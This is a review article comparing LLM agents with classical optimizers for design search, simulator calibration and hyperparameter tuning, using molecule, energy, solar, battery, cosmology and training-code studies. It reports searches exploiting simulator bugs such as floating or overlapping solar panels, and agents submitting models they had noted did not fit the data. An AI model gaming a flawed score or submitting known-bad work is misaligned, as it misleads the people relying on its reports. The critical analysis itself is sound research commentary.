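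The agent was right 80% of the time about whether a modification would weaken the binding. Always predicting "weaker" would have been more accurate, since 88% of the modifications did weaken it. When the two outcomes count equally, the agent scores 68% and the constant prediction 50%, so the agent did have some useful knowledge.

Cha and colleagues treated the agent's general rules more strictly. The agent formulated 35 rules and tested 28 of them on newly designed pairs of molecules. Nineteen passed, compared with about three expected by chance at the threshold used. Only seven of those also passed a check for other explanations, such as molecular size, and these seven amounted to four distinct claims. One is that a carbon–carbon triple bond next to the phosphorus atom strengthens binding. This claim emerged in four separate campaigns, and DFT calculations on three molecules agreed with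 it. Those calculations used the same approximation that MatterSim was trained to reproduce, so they could reveal errors in the network but not in the approximation itself.

The score also does not account for how hard a molecule is to make. Early searches drifted towards molecules full of halogen atoms, so Cha and colleagues banned halogens in five of the ten campaigns. In the other five, the agent again favoured heavily halogenated molecules. For each of these molecules, the campaigns also produced a halogen-free one that was at least as good on both binding and estimated ease of synthesis. Cha and colleagues did not make or measure any of the ligands.

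### An energy system designed in 50 simulations

*AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026), from October 2026, includes the comparison with other search methods that *PerovAgent* lacks. The task is to choose the energy equipment for an office building in Naples. The agent can install solar panels, a wind turbine, a combined heat and power unit, solar-thermal collectors, a gas boiler, a battery and a heat pump, or leave any of them out. This gives seven yes-or-no choices and 18 numerical settings. The simulator takes a year of hourly demand, based on measured consumption, and works out the cheapest way to run the equipment. The score is the net present cost over 25 years:

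cost = equipment and replacements − value left at the end + fixed running costs + 15.62 × yearly energy cost.

All terms are in today's money, and the factor 15.62 converts 25 equal yearly payments to their present value at a 4% discount rate. A design that leaves any demand unmet is invalid.

The agent is one of three Claude models working inside Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Its loop adapts autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's setup for letting an agent run machine-learning experiments. Each of the 50 experiments goes as follows:

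1. The agent reads its instructions, the current design and a history of earlier trials.
2. It writes down the change it plans, the reason and the effect it expects.
3. It edits the configuration file, changing one to three related settings.
4. It launches the simulator. A script first checks the file and blocks any value outside the permitted range, at no cost to the budget.
5. The simulator returns the total cost and a breakdown by technology.
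6. A second script keeps the design if it is valid and cheaper than the best so far. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. It logs the outcome either way.

The model therefore can't accept a bad design based on its own reasoning alone. Only a written instruction prohibited it from opening or changing the simulator, but Buonanno and colleagues checked the records afterwards and found no violations in any run.

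The study compared the agent with random search, TPE and a simple evolution strategy. The evolution strategy starts from the same design as the agent and follows the same rule for keeping changes, but picks one to three changes at random. Each method had ten runs, with 50 simulations per run for the agents and 300 for the other methods.

| Method | Best cost (€ million) | Median cost (€ million) | Runs within 1% of the best design | Median simulations to get there |
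|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 3.756 | 4.053 | 0 of 10 | – |
| TPE | 3.568 | 3.596 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Evolution strategy | 3.534 | 3.557 | 5 of 10 | 192 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.526 | 3.526 | 10 of 10 | 27.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.526 | 3.526 | 8 of 10 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.526 | 3.526 | 10 of 10 | 18 |

The best design has a 700-kilowatt heat pump, 2,000 square metres of solar panels, 260 square metres of solar-thermal collectors, a 100-kilowatt-hour battery and a small combined heat and power unit. It costs about €43,000 less than TPE's best design and €8,000 less than the evolution strategy's. Buonanno and colleagues consider these differences small next to the uncertainty in their assumptions. The agent's main advantage is that it needed far fewer simulations. That mattered little here, because a simulation takes seven seconds and an Opus run costs about two dollars,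 but it would matter if each simulation took hours.

Because the evolution strategy keeps changes by the same rule as the agent, the agent's advantage must come from which changes it tries. Choosing those changes need not involve much reasoning about energy. According to the paper's cost tables, 11 of the 18 numerical settings are free: seven efficiencies, three inverter ratings and the power of the battery. Anyone who notices this can set them at or near their upper limits and search over the other seven. The agents could see it in the cost breakdown, while the other methods received only the total cost and had to find good values by trial and error. Running TPE or the evolution strategy with the free settings already fixed would have been a fairer test of the agent's judgement, but Buonanno and colleagues did not do this.

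They tested how much the agents relied on the file of prices and technical data they had supplied. Without it, Opus still found the best design in eight of ten runs, and Haiku's median result did not change. The simulator's output apparently contained most of what the agents needed.

The runs varied more than the median costs suggest. Opus ended at the best design in all ten runs, Sonnet in six and Haiku in one, although Haiku's other runs came close. Two Sonnet runs got stuck with an 800-kilowatt heat pump, which added about €136,000 to the cost. In both, the agent had tried 750 kilowatts early on, when the building had no other source of heat, and a little of the cooling demand went unmet because the heat pump also had to make hot water at the same hours. The agent attributed the shortfall to the peak in cooling demand and treated 800 kilowatts as the minimum. It later added solar-thermal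 collectors, which could have supplied some of the hot water, but never tried a smaller heat pump again, and one of the two runs ended by describing the search as "Fully converged". The Opus runs that met the same problem did try a smaller heat pump after adding collectors, and they got down to 700 kilowatts.

Nobody has built this system. The best design has every efficiency at its upper limit because the simulator assigns no cost to efficiency, though a better battery or inverter might cost a real buyer more. The solar panels and the battery are also as large as the rules allow, so different limits would give a different design. Omissions in a simulator mislead any good search, whether or not it uses a language model. The best designs from TPE and the evolution strategy have the same solar area and similarly high efficiencies.

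### Solar panels that float

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), from Google, describes the clearest documented case of a search exploiting simulator errors. A language model wrote programs that arrange solar panels in three dimensions. A simulator traced sunlight onto the panels over 21 June in Boston, and the search kept building on the programs whose designs collected the most energy.

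The first designs collected about four times as much light as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air because the simulator calculated only light and shadow, not whether panels were supported. Brenner and colleagues used a coding agent to help add a check that every panel connects to the ground through other panels. The next high-scoring designs used tiny slivers and stacked panels less than a millimetre apart. The ray-tracing code missed surfaces that close together, so several panels could collect the same light without shading one another. Other designs placed panels outside the permitted area to avoid shade.

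After the fixes, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel. It also collected 2.9% more than an open cube that human researchers had designed with the same panel area. Another design reached 89% of the cube's output with 40% less material, which may be the more useful result if panels are expensive.

The repaired scores still need careful interpretation. When Brenner and colleagues raised the limit on panel area from 5 to 20 times the footprint, the best result fell slightly. The higher limit still allows the earlier, better design, so the search failed to find it. They instead suggest that the drop reflects a physical limit caused by panels shading one another. The design the search found has panels tilted at exactly 19 degrees to match the noon sun on 21 June. The simulator covers a single day, so the score doesn't account for the much lower winter sun.

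### Checking a design outside its simulator

Adding physical constraints is the easiest remedy. Cha and colleagues rejected any molecule whose bonds changed during the simulation or whose binding energy was implausibly strong. *AutoEnergyDesign* limits the total efficiency of the combined heat and power unit to 90%, so no design can produce more energy than it takes in. These constraints only catch flaws that someone has anticipated, and Brenner and colleagues had to inspect the winning designs to find theirs.

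A second simulator can reveal unforeseen flaws in the first, provided it doesn't share them. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) gives an example with a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open. By changing about 1,650 values in the stent's computer model, an agent lowered the simulated strain by a third for $19 in model calls. Tosca, a conventional shape optimizer, lowered it by a tenth from the same starting point. A design from the agent's pilot sessions then went through a separate simulation that the agent had never used and that was more detailed, including crimping and damage. The design showed 14% less strain than the original stent, and its most damaged spot had 63% less damage at full expansion. The improvement therefore didn't depend on a quirk of the first simulator, although both models could still be wrong about real magnesium.

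Only a laboratory test can settle whether a proposed material works. *S1-MatAgent* (2025) reports experimental verification of alloy catalysts that an agent designed for hydrogen production. *A closed-loop AI framework for hypothesis-driven and interpretable materials design* (2025) goes further and uses laboratory measurements to guide the search. Human scientists, not laboratory robots, made six randomly chosen perovskites and measured their purity with X-rays. A language model then used the results to propose the next candidates. The project covered 30 of 850,668 possible compositions in five rounds, and the share of high-purity candidates rose over those rounds.

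This loop has no simulator, so it can't exploit simulator errors, but it can still exploit a gap in the measurement. X-rays show whether a sample is a single phase, but a single-phase sample may still make a poor solar cell.

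## Tests in which the true parameters are known

In calibration, unlike design, testers can check an agent's answer without building anything. They choose a set of parameters, run the simulator with them and save the output as if it were a measurement. They then give the agent the simulator and the output, and ask it to recover the hidden parameters.

Suppose a tester sets the coffee cup's h to 47 and C to 1,000 and gives the agent only the cooling curve. The tester can score the answer by its curve error, which is how far the agent's simulated temperatures are from the target, and by its parameter error, which is how far its h and C are from the true values. An agent that answers 94 and 2,000 has a curve error of zero and a parameter error of 100%.

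Real data show only the curve error, because the true parameters are unknown. The main benefit of a test with known parameters is that it also lets testers measure the parameter error, but they do not always report it.

These tests are usually easier than real calibration in one respect. The same simulator is used to produce the data and to fit them, so a perfect fit always exists. A real battery may not match the simulator at any parameter values.

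### How Battery-Sim-Agent searches

Chen and colleagues presented Battery-Sim-Agent at the KDD conference in August 2026. It uses the simulator PyBaMM, which solves equations for how lithium moves through a battery's electrodes and electrolyte and reacts at the electrode surfaces. The main version of the agent runs on OpenAI's 2025 model o3.

The agent starts each task with a published parameter set and some rules of thumb from the developers, for example that a thicker negative electrode raises the capacity. In a warm-up phase, it tries 20 variations on the starting values and summarizes the results as its own rules. One is that a 10% thicker negative electrode raises the capacity strongly but makes the simulation fail at high currents. The agent uses these rules in place of the gradient, which would show how the error responds to each parameter.

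The main search then runs for up to 80 rounds:

1. The simulator runs with the current parameters.
2. The scaffold compares the output with the target and lists the differences. These include the errors in capacity and voltage, how many seconds too early or too late a charging stage ends, and how far the flat part of the voltage curve has shifted. The agent also receives a plot of the two curves and a note on whether the simulation finished.
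3. The agent states a hypothesis about the physical cause. An early drop in voltage, for example, may mean that lithium moves too slowly through the electrolyte.
4. The agent proposes a change, Δθ, to the parameters that its hypothesis implicates.
5. The scaffold computes the new parameters as θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ + ηₜΔθₜ). Here ηₜ is a step size, and Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the limit.
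6. The scaffold adds the feedback, the change and the agent's reason to a memory that the agent can use in later rounds.

The formula in step 5 is an ordinary gradient step with the language model's proposal in place of the gradient. Like gradient methods, the agent adjusts parameters locally and does not explore their whole range.

### Results on 200 simulated batteries

To build the test, Chen and colleagues took five published parameter sets for lithium-ion cells, such as Chen2020 (named after a different Chen) and Ecker2015. In "regular" mode they changed several parameters together, using 12 combinations that a manufacturer might plausibly produce. In "extreme" mode they changed one of nine parameters by a larger amount, for example halving or doubling the particle size in an electrode. The changed values served as the hidden true parameters. They simulated each battery at one of three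 speeds, with a full charge taking from about five hours to about half an hour, and dropped cases that crashed the simulator or changed the capacity by less than 1%. They then drew 100 tasks per mode at random from the remaining cases.

The table gives the average percentage error of the final curves. "Defaults" are the published values without any tuning.

| Parameter set | Mode | Defaults | Bayesian optimization | Agent with GPT-OSS | Agent with o3 |
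|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2020 | regular | 159.09 | 211.97 | 38.05 | 12.60 |
| ORegan2022 | regular | 160.47 | 81.73 | 46.34 | 34.18 |
| Ecker2015 | regular | 108.42 | 27.37 | 7.63 | 0.77 |
| Prada2013 | regular | 79.16 | 56.31 | 23.74 | 5.97 |
| Marquis2019 | regular | 122.60 | 13.54 | 9.55 | 1.27 |
| Chen2020 | extreme | 119.32 | 159.41 | 23.66 | 23.38 |
| ORegan2022 | extreme | 181.95 | 84.55 | 50.88 | 19.44 |
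| Ecker2015 | extreme | 100.43 | 137.31 | 45.47 | 27.85 |
| Prada2013 | extreme | 150.65 | 17.05 | 23.96 | 59.14 |
| Marquis2019 | extreme | 108.00 | 8.42 | 19.50 | 48.34 |

In regular mode, the agent with o3 had a lower error than Bayesian optimization on all five sets, for example 0.77% against 27.37% on Ecker2015. In extreme mode, its error was lower on three sets but clearly higher on Prada2013 and Marquis2019.

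Chen and colleagues attribute the two losses to defaults that were already close to the target, which left the agent little room to improve. But in their results, the defaults on Prada2013 were off by 151%, more than on Chen2020 or Ecker2015, where the agent won. On both sets where the agent lost with o3, it did better with GPT-OSS, an open model from 2025, so the problem may lie in how o3 searched.

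The paper presents the GPT-OSS version as a test of what explicit reasoning adds. But GPT-OSS and o3 are different models, so their results could differ for many other reasons. In a separate task, fitting the loss of capacity over 200 charging cycles, GPT-OSS did slightly better, with an error of 1.37% against 1.77%.

On some batteries, every method failed. In one ORegan2022 task with fast charging, the default parameters made the simulator crash partway through the first charge. Only 1 of the agent's 20 warm-up runs and 2 of its later runs finished. With almost nothing except crashes to learn from, GPT-OSS, o3 and Bayesian optimization all failed to make progress.

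### How strong was the optimizer?

On Chen2020 in regular mode, Bayesian optimization ended with a larger percentage error (212%) than the untuned defaults (159%). Since a search method returns its best trial, it must have either not tried the defaults, minimized something other than the percentage error, or both.

The optimizer probably never tried the default parameter values. Chen and colleagues started it from points spread evenly over the permitted range, but they started the agent from the defaults. They had created the hidden true values by altering those defaults, so in extreme mode the agent's starting point differed from the true values in only one parameter. Anyone tuning a real battery would give an optimizer the published defaults as its first trial, which takes one line of code.

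The results also depend on the error measure. A percentage error becomes enormous when the true value is close to zero, as the current is at the end of a charge. The root mean squared error (RMSE) does not divide by the true value. By RMSE, the optimizer more than halved the defaults' error on Chen2020, from 5.47 to 2.50, though the agent still did better, at 1.18. On ORegan2022 in regular mode, RMSE reverses the ranking, and the optimizer (2.27) does better than the agent (2.41).

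A few disastrous runs may also account for much of the gap between the agent's and the optimizer's average errors. On Prada2013 in regular mode, the optimizer's error averaged 56%, with a spread of ±222 points. If there were 20 such tasks, one error of about 1,000% and nineteen of about 6%, which is the agent's average, would give roughly these figures. Chen and colleagues also report a lower median error for the agent, so outliers don't explain all of its advantage. Avoiding disastrous runs is useful in itself, but an engineer using an optimizer can often avoid them by restarting it when the fit is obviously bad.

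Differential evolution, another classical method, did much better on the one case reported, a Chen2020 battery. It creates a new trial by adding the difference between two earlier trials to a third, and keeps the new trial if it scores better than the one it would replace. Using a single score as feedback, it reached an error of 1.00%, which shows that a search without any physical reasoning can fit at least one of these batteries closely. The paper does not give the agent's result on the same battery or the number of simulations that differential evolution used, so this does not show that differential evolution beats the agent. CMA-ES generally failed to converge.

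The paper also does not state how many trials the optimizer had in the main comparison, where the agent could use 100 simulations, including the warm-up. In a separate timing test on one battery, both methods had 20 steps, and the agent took 322 seconds while the optimizer took 541. The agent spent 249 seconds waiting for o3. Each simulation took about three seconds, so about 85 more could have been run in that time.

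The same timing test appears to contain an error. Chen and colleagues report that the optimizer's time per trial rose from 44 seconds over the first five trials to 477 seconds over the last five. But five trials of 477 seconds would take 40 minutes, and the whole run took nine. The figures look like running totals. If so, each trial took roughly 15 to 30 seconds, and the steep rise did not occur.

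### Which parts of the agent mattered

An ablation removes one component at a time to see how much each contributes. Chen and colleagues did this on eight Chen2020 batteries with 15 rounds each, using Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, instead of o3.

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 3.33% |
| Without the developers' rules of thumb | 5.44% |
| With a single score as feedback | 6.64% |
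| Without memory of earlier rounds | 32.94% |

Memory made by far the largest difference. This is not very surprising, because no search method, including one based on a Gaussian process, works well without the data from its earlier trials.

The feedback result is more relevant to the case for agents. When the agent received only a single score, its error doubled, which suggests that it uses the detailed differences between the curves. But the test covered only eight batteries, and the paper gives no measure of spread for the averages, so one or two bad runs could explain the increase.

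Chen and colleagues also gave the richer feedback to numerical methods. Differential evolution reached 3.68% when it used a weighted sum of several error measures, worse than the 1.00% it reached with one score, and a multi-objective form of Bayesian optimization failed completely. They conclude that detailed feedback helps only when something can reason about it. But a weighted sum is still a single number, so differential evolution never received the information in the curves that the agent did.

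Model size mattered as much as any part of the scaffold. With the full scaffold, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an error of 30.08%, and the 14-billion version had an error of 4.02%. The 32-billion version without memory had an error close to that of the 7-billion version with the full scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the scaffold made little difference compared with the model on other scientific tasks.

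### Did the agent recover the parameters?

The percentages so far all refer to curve-matching error. Chen and colleagues describe the agent's advantage in one place as a 67–95% reduction in curve-matching error and in another as the same reduction in parameter estimation error. Only the first description fits their results.

They offer two pieces of evidence that the curve error can stand in for the parameter error. For 50 tasks, they tracked both errors from round to round, and the two fell together every time, with a rank correlation of exactly 1. So no round in any of the 50 runs improved the curve while moving the parameters away from their true values. That would be remarkable for an agent that tests hypotheses, some of which must be wrong. Small steps along a straight line from the defaults to the true values could easily produce the same pattern.

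Even if the correlation comes from real searches, it shows only that both errors fell, not how far the agent was from the true parameter values when it stopped. A run could halve both errors and still end with a badly wrong electrode thickness. The paper does not report the final parameter errors.

The second piece of evidence is a test on charging speeds outside the fitted data. It compares three sets of parameters, labelled "perfect", "5% noise" and "default". The "perfect" set has an error of exactly 0.00% at every speed, which is what the true parameters would give. The "5% noise" set has errors of 1.5 to 2.0% and seems to be the true parameters with 5% noise added. None of the three is identified as the agent's answer. The test shows that parameters close to the true ones predict new conditions well, but it does not show whether the agent found such parameters.

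### Calibrating a simulated universe

*Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (Tirapongprasert and Ho, 2026) describes a test with known true parameters in which each simulation takes a lot of computation. The agent, AgenticTuner, runs on Claude Sonnet 5 and was released in October 2026. It has to calibrate MP-Gadget, a program that simulates how dark matter, gas, stars and black holes evolve in a box-shaped region of the universe.

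The agent can adjust 12 parameters. Five describe the universe as a whole, including its matter density and σ₈, the overall strength of clustering. The other seven describe how winds from galaxies and energy from black holes push gas around. The target is the matter power spectrum, P, which measures how strongly matter clusters at each length scale. The error is the same χ² that astronomers use for galaxy fits, divided by the number of length scales. The uncertainty used in χ² is the statistical noise from observing a limited volume. The search succeeds when the error falls below 1, which means the average mismatch is smaller than the expected noise.

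Language models tend to perform worse as their conversation grows, so the scaffold starts a new instance of Sonnet 5 for every trial. Each instance knows only what it can read in the files:

- a record of every earlier trial and its result
- a lab notebook, where earlier instances wrote down their reasoning and lessons
- the simulator's source code and documentation
- a guide by human scientists that links symptoms in the spectrum to parameters

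The guide recommends raising σ₈ if clustering is too weak by a similar factor at all scales. If clustering is too weak only at small scales, it recommends weakening the galactic winds first and adjusting the black hole parameters only with caution. It also ranks the parameters by how reliably the spectrum responds to them.

Before using a trial, the agent can run CAMB as often as it likes. CAMB estimates the spectrum in seconds from the five cosmological parameters but ignores winds and black holes. The agent must then write its reasoning in the notebook before it launches the full simulation, so that it cannot invent a prediction afterwards. The instance exits, and a later one reads the result. Because each instance starts afresh, rereading the files takes up about 30% of the agent's work.

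Over 20 experiments with different hidden parameters, the agent needed a median of 8.5 simulations to reach the target, compared with 17.5 for Bayesian optimization. The central 68% of results ranged from 6.0 to 14.1 for the agent and from 14.4 to 24.2 for the optimizer, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Each simulation occupies 32 processor cores, so halving the number of simulations matters far more here than in the battery test.

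The result does not show why the agent was faster. The optimizer had no guide, no source code and no probe, and it received one number per trial instead of a spectrum. It also began with five random trials across the whole 12-parameter range, while the agent began from a supplied guess. Those five trials are more than half of the nine-trial gap, although a Gaussian process needs some data to start with.

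A classical method could use much of the same help. For example, someone could run an optimizer on the free probe to choose the cosmological parameters, then use the computationally demanding simulations to adjust the two or three parameters ranked most reliable in the guide. If that took about nine simulations, most of the agent's advantage would come from the guide and the probe. Tirapongprasert and Ho conclude that knowledge written in ordinary language significantly improves the search, but they did not test this by removing components, and they leave such tests to future work.

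Some of that knowledge came from an earlier version of the experiment, which used a smaller box. The agent's instructions mention that setting σ₈ below its true value in that version could imitate much of the effect of winds and black holes. A scientist could fairly tell a colleague this, but an optimizer can't use the information unless someone builds it in.

### Good fits with the wrong parameters

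Tirapongprasert and Ho do examine the parameter errors. In their runs, the agent usually changed only two to five of the 12 parameters and left the others at their starting values. The final error in an unchanged parameter is the error of the starting guess, so the agent did not measure that parameter. Even in runs that reached the target, some of the parameters the agent changed ended up further from their true values than they started.

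This can happen because winds, black holes and a lower σ₈ all weaken clustering at small scales. An agent can therefore make up for winds that are too weak by choosing a σ₈ that is too low. In one of the two runs shown in detail, the agent matched the spectrum mainly by adjusting the winds, and in the other mainly by adjusting σ₈.

They attribute this to the power spectrum rather than to a fault in the agent, which seems right. Any matching set of parameters will do for a simulation with realistic clustering, but learning how strong galactic winds are would also require a second observable that responds differently to winds and σ₈.

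Classical methods have the same problem. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models (2026)* reports a known-answer test of a climate model that didn't use a language model. The best fits reproduced the synthetic observations almost exactly, but each recovered only two or three parameters correctly, and these varied from case to case.

With real data, implausible values may be the only sign that the fitted parameters are wrong. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.6 27B to fit a model of anal cancer to observed cancer rates. The ten unknown parameters were the yearly chances, in ten age groups, that a precancerous lesion heals by itself. The agent matched the observed rates in 16 simulations, with a lower error than a Bayesian method reached in 110. But the fitted chances jumped up and down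 from one age group to the next, which makes no clinical sense.

Gómez-Guillén and colleagues then told the agent that the chance of healing must not rise with age. The jumps disappeared, and the error increased more than tenfold, to about the level of the Bayesian method with the same constraint. The fit with the best score was therefore the least believable. Nobody knows the true chances, so the smoother values could also be wrong.

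An agent can check for this problem before it spends its budget. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, pair a team of language-model agents with an ordinary program that computes how much each simulated reading, fᵢ, changes when each parameter, θⱼ, changes slightly:

Sᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂θⱼ.

The program then looks for a combination of parameter changes that leaves every reading the same. For the coffee cup, the temperature T satisfies

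h·∂T/∂h + C·∂T/∂C = 0

at every moment, so raising h and C by the same small percentage has no effect on the curve. If it finds such a combination, the program also checks whether a different experiment of the same kind would separate the parameters. The agent can then keep searching, run a better experiment, or stop because no experiment of that kind can help.

Shetty and Braga-Neto applied this check to DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which agents experiment on simulated worlds and explain their laws. In two of the worlds, a top grade required a distinction that no permitted experiment could reveal. All 15 models with accurate predictions in those worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where the data could determine the right explanation. A low grade in the two flawed worlds is therefore weak evidence about how well an agent reasons.

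### Good fits with the right parameters

A good fit and correct parameters do go together when the experiments are informative enough. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave 16 language models descriptions of four simulated machines, noisy measurements and the size of the noise. The machines were a mass on a spring, a sled with friction, an electric motor and a battery-powered drive. The agents had to build a model of each machine from standard components and find its parameters, which is harder than tuning a finished simulator.

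Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on all four machines in every attempt. Each model made only three to five attempts per machine, so the true success rates could be well below 100%. Seven of the 16 models never produced an acceptable fit.

Across the other nine models, 85 runs fitted the data to about the noise level, and 76 of them also got the parameters right, mostly to within 1 to 5%. The remaining nine lacked a quantity that Frochte and Schmidt could compare with the hidden model. None of the 85 failed the parameter check outright, which is much better than the cosmology and climate results. The data probably explain the difference, since Frochte and Schmidt checked only quantities, or combinations of quantities, that their experiments could determine.

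One of the nine undecided runs shows what can still go wrong. Qwen3.8, with 27.8 billion parameters, fitted the battery-powered drive to 1.03 times the noise, including on an experiment it had not used for fitting. Its model of the drive also passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. But its motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. The current i in the motor follows

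L·di/dt = U − R·i − kₑ·ω,

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance and ω the speed. The constant kₑ sets the voltage that the turning motor generates. In a real motor of this type, the same constant also sets the torque. The agent fitted the two separately, and its kₑ was only about half its torque constant. Multiplying U, R, L and kₑ by the same factor leaves the current and speed unchanged, so no measurement of current and speed could reveal the error. Comparing the energy going in with the energy coming out revealed it at once.

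Most of the failures were much simpler. Of 48 valid models that did not fit well enough, 40 did not match even the data the agents had used for fitting. The agents knew the size of the noise and could have found this with one division. In 23 of the 40 cases, the agent mentioned the mismatch or a limitation of the model in its report but submitted the model anyway.

### When the simulator is wrong

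All of these tests assume that the right parameters lie within the simulator's range. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, drops that assumption. It also covers much stronger models than o3 or Claude Sonnet 5.

An agent has to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how quickly it loses heat to the air. It receives the result of one heating experiment, designs up to four more and fits a simulator to the data. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so the testers know the true values. In some tasks the plate has a feature that the agent's simulator lacks, such as a glued joint or a conductivity that changes with temperature. For each property, the agent must give a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

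An agent that judges its own uncertainty well should be right about 95% of the time. On the tasks with missing physics, and at each model's default settings, the results were:

| Model | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% |
| Three open models | 20–38% |

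The test also asked each agent to predict a measurement at higher power and longer duration than its own experiments allowed. Astra and the current Claude models gave a range that contained the result in every one of these tasks, including those where they had the material's properties wrong. Success under unseen conditions is therefore weaker evidence of correct parameters than it seems. Chen and colleagues offer this kind of evidence for batteries.

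Weston and colleagues score each range from l to u, on a logarithmic scale, as

score = (u − l) + 40 × (the distance by which the range misses the truth),

with lower scores being better. A wide range costs a little, and a range that misses costs a lot. In a practice task, the true conductivity at room temperature was 0.70 and rose as the plate warmed, but the simulator treated it as constant. Opus 5.5 heated the plate hard in every experiment and reported 0.80 to 1.75, for a score of 2.66. Astra added gentle experiments, in which the plate stayed close to room temperature, and reported 0.68 to 0.72, for a score of 0.025. Opus could have found the answer from its own data, because a straight line through its two fits gives 0.71 at zero heating.

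Astra and Fable 5.2 mostly succeeded by designing experiments in which the faulty simulator was still accurate. They used gentle heating, or ended experiments before heat could escape through the sides, and usually based their answer on one dataset that the simulator could reproduce. Naming the missing effect was neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct measurement. Astra named it in only 66% of these tasks, but when it did not, 82% of its ranges still contained the true value. When Opus named the effect, only 77% of its ranges contained the true value.

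More reasoning helped the weaker Claude 5.5 models. At its second-highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 was right 97% of the time, but it wrote about 47,000 tokens (units of text) per task instead of 3,500. Qwen3.8 wrote even more, about 70,000 tokens per task, but was right only 38% of the time. Even at its highest setting, Opus ran a low-power experiment in only 18% of tasks, compared with 70% for Astra at its default. Opus improved mainly by choosing more carefully which of its existing data to trust.

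## Hyperparameter search under equal budgets

When the best answer is unknown, testers can only judge a tuning agent by comparing it with other methods given the same budget. Hyperparameter tuning suits this kind of test because a small training run takes minutes and good classical optimizers are free.

### An early comparison with random search

*Large Language Model Agent for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Liu, Gao and Li, 2024) presented AgentHPO, which divides the work between two agents. The Creator reads a description of the dataset, the model, the goal and the permitted range of each hyperparameter, then proposes settings and gives its reasons. The Executor changes the configuration, trains the model, analyses the training log and records the result for the Creator to use in the next trial.

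The tests covered 12 tasks, including image classification, translation, film recommendation and house-price prediction. With GPT-4, the agent's best result after ten trials was on average 6.66% better than random search and 1.52% better than what the paper calls the best human result. With GPT-3.5, it was 3.83% better than random search.

Liu and colleagues used the best of 100 random trials in that comparison to represent the best a person could do, without having anyone tune the hyperparameters by hand. They chose 100 because that many random trials have a 99% chance of including at least one setting from the best 5% of the search grid. The calculation is correct (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.994), but it applies to random search and doesn't show how well an engineer would do.

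The agent's lead was largest on the first trial, where GPT-4 was 61% ahead of a single random draw. That lead comes from prior knowledge, since a sensible guess easily beats a random draw from a wide range. Random search was the only baseline, so AgentHPO showed that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could suggest reasonable settings for common models, but not that it could search better than an optimizer.

### An agent that edits training code

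Karpathy's autoresearch gives the agent much more freedom. The agent may change anything in the file that contains the model and training procedure, but it must not edit the file that prepares the data and computes the score. A person writes the instructions in a third file. In each trial, the agent edits the code, trains a small language model for five minutes and checks the score. According to Karpathy's announcement, quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the agent saves each improvement to the script's version history, so the improvements accumulate.

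The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. A byte has eight bits, so a score of 1 means the model could compress the text to an eighth of its size.

According to the blog VibeCodeHQ, Karpathy left the agent running for about 48 hours, and it found about 20 improvements that all carried over to a model twice as deep. This is encouraging, but it is a single run with no comparison to another search method.

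### Nine methods with 24 hours each

In March 2026, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues compared nine hyperparameter search methods in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU, enough for about 288 full trials, and repeated every search with three random seeds. All the methods started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991.

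A program collected the named constants in Karpathy's script to build the search space. This gave 14 hyperparameters, including the number of layers, two batch sizes, four learning rates and the pattern of attention across layers. Ferreira and colleagues chose the ranges by hand.

Four of the methods were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimization that replaces the Gaussian process with a set of decision trees. Four relied on a language model. Two of these were versions of LLAMBO, in which the model predicts how well untried settings will score. The other two were agents, one that could change only the 14 settings and one that could edit the code. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model.

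Ferreira and colleagues mainly used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, with reasoning switched off. They also ran Centaur and the code-editing agent with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the average best score, the spread between seeds, and the share of trials that crashed because the GPU ran out of memory.

| Method | Best score (bits per byte) | Spread | Memory failures |
|---|---|---|---|
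| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Agent editing code, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO (version true to its paper) | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
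| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO (Optuna version) | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent with 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

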